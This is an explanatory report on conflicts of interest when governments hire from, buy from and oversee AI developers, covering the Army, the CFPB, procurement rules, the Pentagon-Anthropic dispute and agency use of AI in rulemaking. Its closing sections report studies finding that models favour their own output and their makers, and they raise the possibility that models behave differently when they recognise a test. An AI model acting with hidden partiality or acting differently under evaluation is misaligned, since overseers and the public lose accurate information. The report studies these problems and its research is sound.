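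Senator Warren (2025) raised this problem with Michael Obadal, the nominee for the second-highest civilian post in the US Army. He was a senior director at Anduril, a weapons company, and planned to keep $250,000 to $500,000 of its stock units. Anduril was about to take over a $22 billion Army contract for headsets. Warren argued that recusal wouldn't be enough, partly because much of the Army's work doesn't count as a particular matter. She quoted OGE's advice to Senate-confirmed nominees that selling is "strongly preferred" because it removes the risk entirely.

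She still wanted Obadal to stay out of cases involving Anduril for four years after selling, as former Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had agreed to do with his former employer.

An agency doesn't have to accept a candidate's offer of recusal. Under federal regulations (eCFR), it can require the candidate to sell the stock as a condition of selection when the conflict affects significant duties of the post.

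### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

The US Army buys from AI developers and doesn't oversee them, but it has tested the limits of recusal for senior people. On 13 June 2025 it swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a part-time Reserve unit intended to let executives serve without leaving their careers. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another developer, Thinking Machines Lab.

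Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (2025) cited an Army spokesman as saying that the four executives would work on broad subjects such as recruiting and training technical staff, with firewalls to protect the Army and the companies. Later that month, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that they would not step aside from business dealings with the Defense Department. Another spokesman, Steve Warren, said "they're not making acquisition decisions". Most of the officials and analysts interviewed liked the idea of bringing in technical talent, but nearly all had concerns about how the Army had done it.

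Steve Warren's assurance covers much less than a recusal would. Someone who never chooses a supplier can still help decide what the Army needs, and that decision may favor one company's products.

On 1 July, according to MeriTalk, the Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The group argued that the executives had a financial interest in the military adopting AI at all. If so, keeping Sankar away from Palantir's contracts would not be enough, because general advice to use more AI could also help Palantir.

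The Army has since described stricter limits. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said in January 2026 that Sankar couldn't deal with any AI programme in his Reserve role but had been very helpful on managing talent. The three new executives joined on 10 June 2026, and include Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, and Sam Pullara, who holds the same post at the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures.

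Army spokesman Orlandon Howard told DefenseScoop that recusal from any matter affecting members' financial interests "is mandatory". He said members file confidential financial disclosures, that lawyers review each task, and that members cannot legally take part in choosing vendors.

The Army also seems to have followed the right order with the newcomers, reviewing their disclosures before assigning them to projects. Howard told Task & Purpose, in *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026), that they had no assignments because officials were still doing that review.

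The 2025 and 2026 accounts may both be accurate. Regulations could have imposed the duty from the beginning, even if no one had yet written down what it meant for each executive. Howard's statement doesn't establish when those details were written down, or whether they have been for every executive.

Outsiders still can't check much. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with influencing the analysis of munitions supply data, industrial investments, and strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. It doesn't mention recusal or identify which members worked on which subjects. Baker's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (2026) reports that Howard also said members advise teams directly on technical changes to systems. Data analysis is Palantir's main business, though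 some of the other work could have little to do with the members' companies.

The financial interests are large compared with the pay. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* puts Sankar's reported stock and options at more than $200 million. A 1 percent rise in their value would be worth about $2 million, or roughly 200 years of pay for a part-time officer earning $10,000 a year.

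The Army could keep members' finances private and still publish the companies and subjects each member must avoid. Similarly, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has recommended that the FDA make public how it determines its advisers' conflicts of interest, and the health department has agreed.

### Warnings at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

A clear instruction to step aside may also have no effect, as reporting on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) suggests. The bureau regulates companies that offer financial services to the public and bars its staff from owning shares in many of them. Gavin Kliger, an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, arrived at the bureau in March 2025.

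In April 2025, ProPublica reported that Kliger held up to $365,000 in Apple, Tesla and two cryptocurrencies, none of which the bureau's staff were allowed to own. A follow-up report added Alphabet, Berkshire Hathaway and Alibaba, which brought the maximum to $715,000. According to a person familiar with the warning, the bureau's ethics lawyers told him on 10 April not to take part in anything that could benefit those holdings.

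Three days later, the bureau's acting director emailed a small group, including Kliger, about coming layoffs. Within hours, the chief information officer gave Kliger access to computer systems so he could "do what you need to do". On 17 April the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 people, including its ethics lawyers. An employee using a pseudonym said in a sworn declaration that Kliger had managed the layoffs and shouted at staff who worked too slowly.

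The White House said that he "did not even manage" the layoffs and had until 8 May to sell. The bureau's rules give new staff 90 days to sell barred holdings, but ethics experts told ProPublica that staff must stay out of matters affecting those holdings in the meantime. So whether he stepped aside matters more than whether he had sold by April.

The criminal case is less certain than the warning suggests. Don Fox, a former general counsel of OGE, called the conduct "a pretty clear-cut violation" of Section 208. A defence lawyer could reply that layoffs across a whole agency are not a particular matter, and that their effect on such large companies was too small to predict. For example, the $25 million penalty Apple paid the bureau in 2024 comes to about 40 cents on a $50,000 holding in a company worth about $3 trillion, though weaker regulation could save a company more than the amount of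 one penalty. The bureau's flat ban on certain shares avoids this argument once the 90 days are over.

Kliger left the bureau on 7 May 2025, the day before the White House's deadline. The email about his departure gave the reason as "detail ended", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Employee Who Screamed for CFPB Job Cuts Leaves Agency* (2025). An appeals court had already halted the layoffs, and the bureau had withdrawn the notices. ProPublica reporter Jake Pearson wrote that it wasn't clear whether Kliger had ever sold the holdings (reproduced on *Jake Pearson's Techdirt Profile*).

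The Campaign Legal Center (2025) asked the bureau's inspector general and OGE to act, arguing that the share ban also covers staff on loan from other agencies for more than 30 days. ProPublica reported that three Democratic senators asked the Justice Department to investigate. The inspector general's office reviewed the bureau's workforce cuts in August 2026 but said it did not assess whether they were lawful, because that question was before the courts (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026).

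By then Kliger had a more senior post as the Pentagon's chief data officer. The Pentagon appointed him in March 2026, and the job includes working with the leading AI developers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026).

The bureau's ethics lawyers could warn Kliger but couldn't keep work away from him. A screener could have told the chief information officer not to give him access to the systems. Even that might have failed, because the bureau's leaders could lay off whoever objected. A recusal that might obstruct an agency's leaders needs someone outside the agency to enforce it, such as an independent inspector.

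### Signs that a recusal is failing

Most failures are less obvious. A tester at the example agency gets a strange result from A's model and asks the engineer at the next desk whether it could be a software fault. The engineer says it probably is, and the tester stops investigating. The advice may be honest and even correct, but the engineer has taken part in a test of A, and no one has recorded it. This will keep happening if the engineer is the only person who can answer such questions, so the agency has to give testers someone else to ask.

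The engineer can also influence a decision before the vote. Suppose a committee must choose one of three danger thresholds for cyberattack tests, and the engineer drafted all three a month earlier. If A's model passes under all of them, it will pass whether or not the engineer votes. Anyone checking the recusal should find out who wrote the options, as well as who chose between them.

Colleagues may also give too much weight to the recused person's known views. Miller told DefenseScoop that Army units respond differently to someone in uniform. He meant this as an advantage of commissioning the executives, but it could also make their casual remarks harder to ignore. An engineer who has trained a famous model may have similar influence at a testing agency, even without a rank.

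A recusal can also be too broad for the person to do the job properly. Someone who must step aside from 70 of every 100 matters is doing less than a third of the job, and managers will be tempted to make exceptions when work piles up. A very short record of recusals is also suspicious. If the example agency expects its engineer to step aside 40 times a year and the screener has recorded only three, either the estimate was badly wrong or the engineer is working on excluded matters.

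### The case for narrow technical secondments

Supporters of secondments can reply that few of these problems arise in a narrow technical job. Someone who repairs servers doesn't draft danger thresholds or vote on them. If 5 of the engineer's 100 tasks involve A, a colleague can take those over without much trouble. The US Tech Force similarly assumes that its participants will stay out of matters affecting their own companies.

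The reply is right about most such jobs, but even a computer administrator may decide whose test runs first or have access to B's confidential files. The sample recusal covers decisions about test order, and the agency can limit the engineer's access to files.

The safest work often makes little use of what the person knows best. Sankar, for example, runs technology at a company that specialises in data and AI, but the Army has had him advise on talent. Sometimes, however, general skill is enough. Miller said the first group also helped the Army place software developers in operational units, which calls for experience of running technical teams but not necessarily a view on any company's product.

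Narrow jobs also tend to grow. An engineer who is good with the servers will soon get requests to look at a failed test, and then to help design the next one. The head of operations should compare the engineer's actual tasks with the written duties every three months. If the tasks now include testing, the agency should take that work away or end the secondment, since a broader recusal would leave the engineer with little of the new job to do.

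## Buying from a company the agency also oversees

A recusal can keep an engineer on leave from developer A out of decisions about A. It doesn't help when the agency buys A's products or hires A, because the whole company has the interest and one person stepping aside wouldn't remove it. American purchasing law deals with this through rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which arise when a contractor's other business biases its work for government or gives it an unfair advantage over other bidders.

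### Three kinds of organisational conflict

The usual categories of conflict of interest come from a 1995 decision by the GAO, which audits the government and also hears complaints from losing bidders. The main federal purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), implies these categories but doesn't state them, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*.

Unequal access to information arises when a company learns something from one government contract that helps it win another. Suppose A's staff are installing A's model on the example agency's computers and can open a folder containing developer B's price quotation. A would have an advantage the next time the two companies compete, even if its staff found the folder by accident.

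A company can also bias the ground rules by helping to write the requirements for a contract it will bid on. If the invented agency pays A to write the requirements for a model that searches case files, A might ask for one that can read a million words at once. A's engineers may sincerely think this is necessary, but if only A's model can do it, no other company can win the contract.

A contractor has impaired objectivity when it has to judge its own work or a rival's. A would have this conflict if the agency paid it to grade the test answers of all four developers' models. A similar conflict could arise if officials used A's model to score bids, including one from A. No federal purchasing rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

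### The rules after the overhaul

A 2022 law required the council that writes the FAR to update its rules on these conflicts. In January 2025, the council proposed rules that defined all three types of conflict. Under the proposal, bidders would have had to disclose any unequal access to information before making an offer, and officials would have had a model clause for limiting a contractor's future work, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025).

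The proposal would also have let purchasing officials accept a manageable conflict if the benefits outweighed the risks. PubKGroup reports that the proposal would not have applied to commercial products. That exemption could have mattered a great deal for AI, because developers sell the government much the same models they sell to businesses.

The council has not put the proposal into force. The Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025, and agencies have been adopting the new text as a temporary departure from the old. The Department of Commerce (2025), which includes the testing centre CAISI, adopted it from 15 January 2026. According to the department's memorandum, the new text leaves out the proposed conflict rules, which later policy will cover. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* gives the same account.

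For now, officials should still start with the older duties in Part 9, which cover "identifying, evaluating, and resolving" organisational conflicts (*9.500 Scope of subpart*). The council is making the overhaul permanent in stages. In June 2026 it proposed changes to 19 parts of the FAR (Edwards, 2026, *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*), and a second round followed in September. An official drafting a contract should therefore check the text the agency currently uses and write the three definitions into the contract.

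The FAR also doesn't cover every deal. The Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the FAR, and used one for a $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025. Agreements to test a developer's model also fall outside the FAR, because they aren't purchases. In both cases, the agency has to write its own conflict-of-interest terms.

### From spotting a conflict to excluding a bidder

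Purchasing officials must look for conflicts as early as possible and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before awarding the contract (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, 2011). Suppose the example agency wants a contractor to build and run cyberattack tests on models from A, B, C and D. A offers to do it for $2 million, and an independent laboratory offers to do it for $2.3 million.

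The official first has to identify the conflict by asking what else A sells, whom it competes with and what it would learn from the work. A's objectivity would be impaired because it would be grading its own model and three rivals' models. It would also have unequal access to information because it would see the rivals' weaknesses before the public did.

The agency might avoid the conflict by buying only testing software from A, inspecting the code, and having its own staff run the tests and grade the answers. If A had already learned something useful for a later competition, the agency could remove the advantage by giving the same information to every bidder.

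Mitigation leaves A in the job but limits what it can do. With an information barrier, A's testing team would work on separate computers and share nothing with the team that builds A's models. This helps with unequal access to information, but the GAO has long treated barriers as nearly irrelevant to impaired objectivity. The testers would still work for A, which profits when its model scores well.

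A subcontractor can help with objectivity if it makes the judgements and reports directly to the agency. It would have to grade all four models, not just A's, because A also gains when B, C and D do badly. A would then be doing little of the work, and the agency might as well hire the subcontractor instead.

If none of this works, the agency can exclude A after giving A its reasons and a chance to respond. Hiring the laboratory instead would cost $300,000 more, which seems reasonable for independent results. The head of an agency can also waive the conflict rules when applying them would not be in the government's interest. A waiver would make more sense if A were the only bidder that could do the work.

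Officials shouldn't exclude a company on suspicion alone. *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* reports that, under the 2025 proposal, a claim that a contractor could theoretically act in bad faith would not have counted as a conflict. Company A's conflict in this example comes from its business, so it exists even if all its staff are honest.

### When the government needs the product

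These rules protect the government from a contractor's interests, but they don't deal with the government's own interest in a product it has come to rely on. If thousands of officials use A's model every day, the department has a reason not to find fault with it, because a finding that the model is unsafe would disrupt their work and embarrass whoever chose it.

This conflict differs from those in earlier sections because no official needs to own shares in A or want a job there. The interest belongs to the institution, so disclosure forms won't reveal it and recusal won't remove it. It can also arise when the agency that tests A doesn't use A's model, because a minister whose department depends on A may control the testers' budget. This is one reason to separate buying from oversight.

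The pressure probably grows with the cost of leaving. Suppose a department's 10,000 staff would each need five hours to learn a new system, at $50 an hour, and rebuilding the software connected to the old one would cost $500,000. Leaving A would then cost $3 million. Retraining the example agency's 40 staff would cost only $10,000. A small testing agency can therefore afford to keep its independence if it doesn't build its main systems around one model.

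### Chatbots for a dollar

In 2025 several developers offered their chatbots to the whole federal government for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, announced these terms:

| Developer | Price per agency | Length of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year from August 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1 | One year from August 2025 |
| Google | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
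| xAI | $0.42 | Eighteen months, to March 2027 |

The prices covered only these first terms, so agencies could not judge the long-run cost from the announcements. OpenAI's offer was due to end in August 2026, and Google's and xAI's had not reached their announced end dates by early December. President Trump disrupted Anthropic's offer by ordering agencies to stop using its models. GSA then suspended the models on USAi, its shared AI service for agencies, on 27 February 2026. It also removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

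Low introductory prices save taxpayers the first year's fees and let agencies try several products before committing money. Officials who have used a model for a year also know far more about what it is worth to them than they could learn from a sales presentation.

The developer gains users who get used to its product. Suppose the department with 10,000 staff pays A one dollar for the first year. A then asks for $30 per person per month, and B offers an equally good model for $20. Switching to B would save $1.2 million a year but cost $3 million at the start, so over a two-year contract the department would spend less by staying with A.

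So A could charge 50 percent more than B and keep the customer. By giving away the first year, A would have lost about $2.4 million in fees at B's price, but it would recover that in two years by charging the higher price. (These figures are illustrative.) A smaller developer might have an equally good model but not enough money to give it away for a year.

An agency can limit the problem by agreeing on the second-year price before its staff start using the model, keeping its files in formats that other systems can read, and running a second model alongside the first. GSA could help by publishing what agencies pay when they renew.

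A cheap product can also spread because someone inside the government has a stake in it. *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* (Reuters, May 2025) cited an earlier Reuters report that Elon Musk's DOGE team was expanding the use of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to analyse government data, potentially in violation of conflict-of-interest laws. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Pentagon to keep its AI contracts competitive, warning of higher prices and of risk concentrated in too few suppliers.

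### Whether connections win contracts

Most of the evidence on connections and contracts comes from outside the AI industry. In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser studied the Pentagon's Senate-confirmed appointees under six administrations. They compared the share prices of companies linked to an appointee, around the time the appointment was announced, with the prices expected from the wider market's movements.

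Companies' share prices rose when their former employees got Pentagon posts, and also when they hired former Pentagon officials. The rise after a Pentagon appointment was larger for senior posts and for appointments that investors had not expected. Close competitors saw no such rise, so general news about military spending is an unlikely explanation.

This is good evidence that investors expected the connection to be worth money. They may have expected favours, but a company can also benefit from someone who understands what the military needs. The share price can't show which of these investors expected, or whether the company went on to win any contracts.

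Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) studied how federal contracts changed after Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections. Companies with Republican-connected directors were more likely to see a large increase in contracts, and those with Democratic-connected directors were more likely to see a large fall. The election changed the value of connections that companies already had, so the result is harder to explain as well-run companies hiring well-connected people.

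Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2021) found that politically connected companies tended to bid low for federal contracts and later renegotiate the amounts, deadlines and incentives in their favour. This is relevant to one-dollar chatbots, since an agency that checks for influence only when it awards a contract could miss influence over later changes. The connections in that study came from campaign donations rather than jobs, so it is evidence of how influence can work but not of what an individual secondee would do.

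The GAO found that 52 defence contractors employed 2,435 former Pentagon officials in 2006 who had been senior or had worked on purchasing. At least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine could have worked on the same contracts they had overseen. A later GAO report found 1,718 such officials at 14 large contractors in 2019. The lower total doesn't show a decline, because the second count covered far fewer companies.

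Nine out of 2,435 is a small share, and those nine may not have done the work in question. But even one official who goes to work for the contractor on a large contract can do a lot of damage, so an agency should record who set the requirements and chose the winner, and check those names again whenever the contractor asks for more money.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys from a developer can also put pressure on it. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

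Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the military was using Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

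Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. One of the laws he used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. He also gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that a model can be hard to remove.

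The Pentagon's case rests on who should control military operations. It argues that a commander can't plan around software that might refuse an order, and that elected governments, not companies, decide what the law allows. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that the military call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

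Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Six Democratic senators called Anthropic's concerns "not unreasonable" in letters to other AI companies, published by Senator Warner's office (2026). They said the designation seemed intended to intimidate companies that might want safeguards.

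Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military purchasing law, Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and given it no fair chance to respond | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude |
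| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

Judge Lin stressed that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had installed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. She took this conduct as a sign that officials didn't really fear sabotage. It could also mean they needed the product too much to avoid it.

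Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted the fear of sabotage as reasonable. He was concerned that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He called the prospect of models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

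On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

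Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier. Refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere would have settled the contract dispute. The harder question is whether the government can also tell unrelated agencies and private companies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The company presented evidence that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, which the government didn't rebut in the California case.

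A threat that large could affect oversight too. A developer that fears losing government business may avoid criticising officials or agree to demands that have nothing to do with the quality of its product. The Commerce Department, which has a centre that tests developers' models, was among the agencies that took steps to comply with Trump's order. The centre's findings about Claude that spring would not have looked fully independent, because reporting a serious fault would have pleased the administration and reporting that Claude was safe would have undercut it.

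### Eight agreements that the public can't read

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. According to MeriTalk, the companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", the kind of broad wording that Anthropic had rejected.

Having eight suppliers should make it easier to drop one, and it reduces the harm if one model fails. But Google, Microsoft and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, also signed testing agreements with CAISI the same month. The government was bringing their products into its most sensitive systems while one of its own offices was looking for faults in those products.

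Outsiders couldn't judge how the Pentagon had handled this when Warren wrote to it and the companies on 6 July, because none of them had published the agreements. She asked seven of the companies to release the full texts, and asked them and the Pentagon to reply by 20 July. She had written to OpenAI in March about its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI had amended that agreement to rule out domestic surveillance, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to allow it.

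Warren also questioned the award to Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. She asked for any communications about it between Pentagon officials and Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*. Her request isn't evidence that any took place. A published explanation of how the Pentagon chose the eight companies would help settle the matter.

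In their March letters, the six senators had asked more detailed questions about which models each company had supplied, what testing it had done, and whether its contract stopped it from telling Congress about unlawful use. They also asked whether company engineers who work inside the military with security clearances could report misuse to bosses who have no clearance.

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as which model supports a particular operation. Those reasons don't apply to the permitted uses, the rules for company staff, the renewal price, or who decides when the parties disagree. It could publish those terms and keep the technical annexes classified.

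### British and European arrangements

Britain combines these roles within a single department. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and it signed one with OpenAI that July. The AI Security Institute, part of the same department, tests both companies' models. The OpenAI memorandum also provides for the company and the institute to exchange more technical information.

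The memorandums are voluntary and don't commit the government to buy anything. They are also public, which makes them easier to examine than the Pentagon's agreements. Still, a company that helps a department explore uses of AI in public services may influence what the department later decides it needs. That would be the biased ground rules problem, arising before any competition begins.

The risk became more concrete in January 2026, when Anthropic announced that the department had chosen it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The £200 million in model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in October adds to the government's reliance on the two companies.

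Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to identify conflicts of interest, take reasonable steps to mitigate them and keep a written assessment. The buyer must exclude a supplier if a conflict gives it an unfair advantage that the buyer can't remove. These duties apply to purchases, so they may not cover an early partnership. The department could address this by writing the same assessment before it signs a memorandum, and by giving rival companies whatever its partner learned about the department's needs.

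The European Commission hired consultancies to help run the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that some of these consultancies did business with the companies the code would cover. They cited Wavestone, a Microsoft partner, and Intellera, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture.

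In American terms, this could be a case of both biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. A consultancy that earns money by installing Microsoft's AI tools has some interest in keeping Microsoft's regulatory duties light. But that interest is indirect, and stricter rules might bring the consultancy more work, because its clients would need help complying.

The Commission also had a reasonable safeguard, since independent experts chaired the working groups and were responsible for the text. How much that helped depends on what the consultants did. Booking rooms and sending out drafts involves little discretion, but summarising hundreds of comments for the chairs involves a lot, because a summary can leave out an objection that no chair has read. The Commission could have left the organisational work to the consultants and had its own staff write the summaries.

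## Using a developer's model for oversight work

A model that summarises comments for an overseer can, like a consultant, leave out an objection that no official has read. If the model comes from a developer the agency oversees, its output may also be less critical of that developer than of other companies. The safeguards for staff don't apply to a model, which owns no shares and fills in no disclosure form, so the agency has to look for bias in what the model produces.

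### How a model differs from a human adviser

An engineer on leave from developer A might advise on a few cases a week. In a single day, the example agency could use A's model to summarise complaints about all four developers, draft test reports, grade rival models' answers and compare A with B, C and D. Every copy of the model has the same bias, whereas human advisers have different biases, so their errors partly cancel out.

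Suppose the invented agency receives 2,500 complaints about A each year, and A's model rates each one as serious or minor. If the model rates 4 percent of them as minor only because they name A, 100 complaints a year get less attention than they should. An official who looked at any one of the 100 might see nothing wrong, since most would be borderline cases.

Using one model for several steps also weakens the agency's checks, for the same reason that an agency wouldn't normally ask a person to check their own work. If A's model sorts the complaints, drafts the report and then reviews the draft, a bias in the sorting may survive the review.

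### AI in American rulemaking

American agencies already use models for similar work. In December 2025 the Transportation Department showed more than 100 of its staff how to draft rules with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, and that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

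The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Other agencies use AI to read public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Transportation Department uses it to sort comments by category and tone, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The White House budget office has explored using AI to sort comments by topic, according to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, which opposes using AI at any stage of rulemaking.

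These examples concern transport, health, finance and general administration rather than AI policy. The Transportation Department comes closest to a conflict of interest, because it regulates driverless cars and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which operates them. If the department used Google's Gemini to draft a rule on driverless cars, the rule would affect Google's sister company.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency has used a model on AI policy. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Archives has advised that AI use for "personal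 convenience" doesn't have to follow recordkeeping rules. Depending on how agencies read that phrase, an official could ask one developer's model to condense another developer's comment and leave no record of it.

A federal appeals court has warned that an agency that relies on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach its duty to consider public comments, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. If an agency used a developer's model to summarise comments on a rule for AI developers, those comments would probably include some from that developer and some from its rivals. The agency would need to show that it had checked the summaries for favouritism.

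An agency that uses a developer's model for oversight work could start by answering the questions that the advocacy group Governing for Impact asked the Office of Personnel Management about a proposed rule. Ascher lists them in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. They include which AI product the agency used and how it chose it, what prompts staff entered, how they checked the output, and whether outsiders were involved. An agency that oversees AI developers should also say whether the product's maker has a stake in the rule.

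### Preference for text like the model's own

A model can favour its maker's products even when they are not named. Researchers often use one model to grade the answers of others, and many models overrate text like their own. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the model's scores with separate "gold" judgements of quality and counts only the difference as bias.

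The size of the bias varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) compared several models as judges on Arena Hard, a set of test questions, and found that their ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 percent below the other judges' ratings to 90 percent above them. Showing the models' real names reduced the preference for their own answers in large models and increased it in smaller ones.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can read images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured output from other models in that family in nine of 12 pairings. An agency that replaces A's model with another company's product built on A's model may therefore keep some of the bias.

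This bias matters most when an agency uses a model to grade tests. If the example agency had A's model mark the answers of all four developers' models, the answers from A's model might gain marks for familiar phrasing. Removing the developers' names wouldn't prevent that. The agency would need people to mark a sample of the answers without seeing the model's marks, and then compare the two sets of marks.

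### Favourable treatment of the maker

Training can also make a model more lenient toward its developer. In the broadest test so far, Finke and Casper (*Corporate Loyalty*, 2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of prompt and had other models score how favourable the answers were.

One measure of partiality compares how favourably a model responds to stories about its maker and to stories about others, after adjusting for some stories being worse and some models being more favourable in general. A score of 0 would mean no difference, and a score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else.

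| Maker | Average partiality of its three models | Clear evidence of bias towards the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | No |

The answers were scored from 1 to 5, so xAI's result amounts to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.14. Few readers would notice differences that small in a single answer. xAI's result matters especially for American agencies because its chatbot, Grok, is among those offered to them for under a dollar.

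Some of the prompts were close to questions a regulator might ask. One included an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked a DeepSeek model whether the allegation was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own data collection. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek.

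For each of the four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest and most capable model showed the least. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behave differently during one. Finke and Casper couldn't rule out either explanation.

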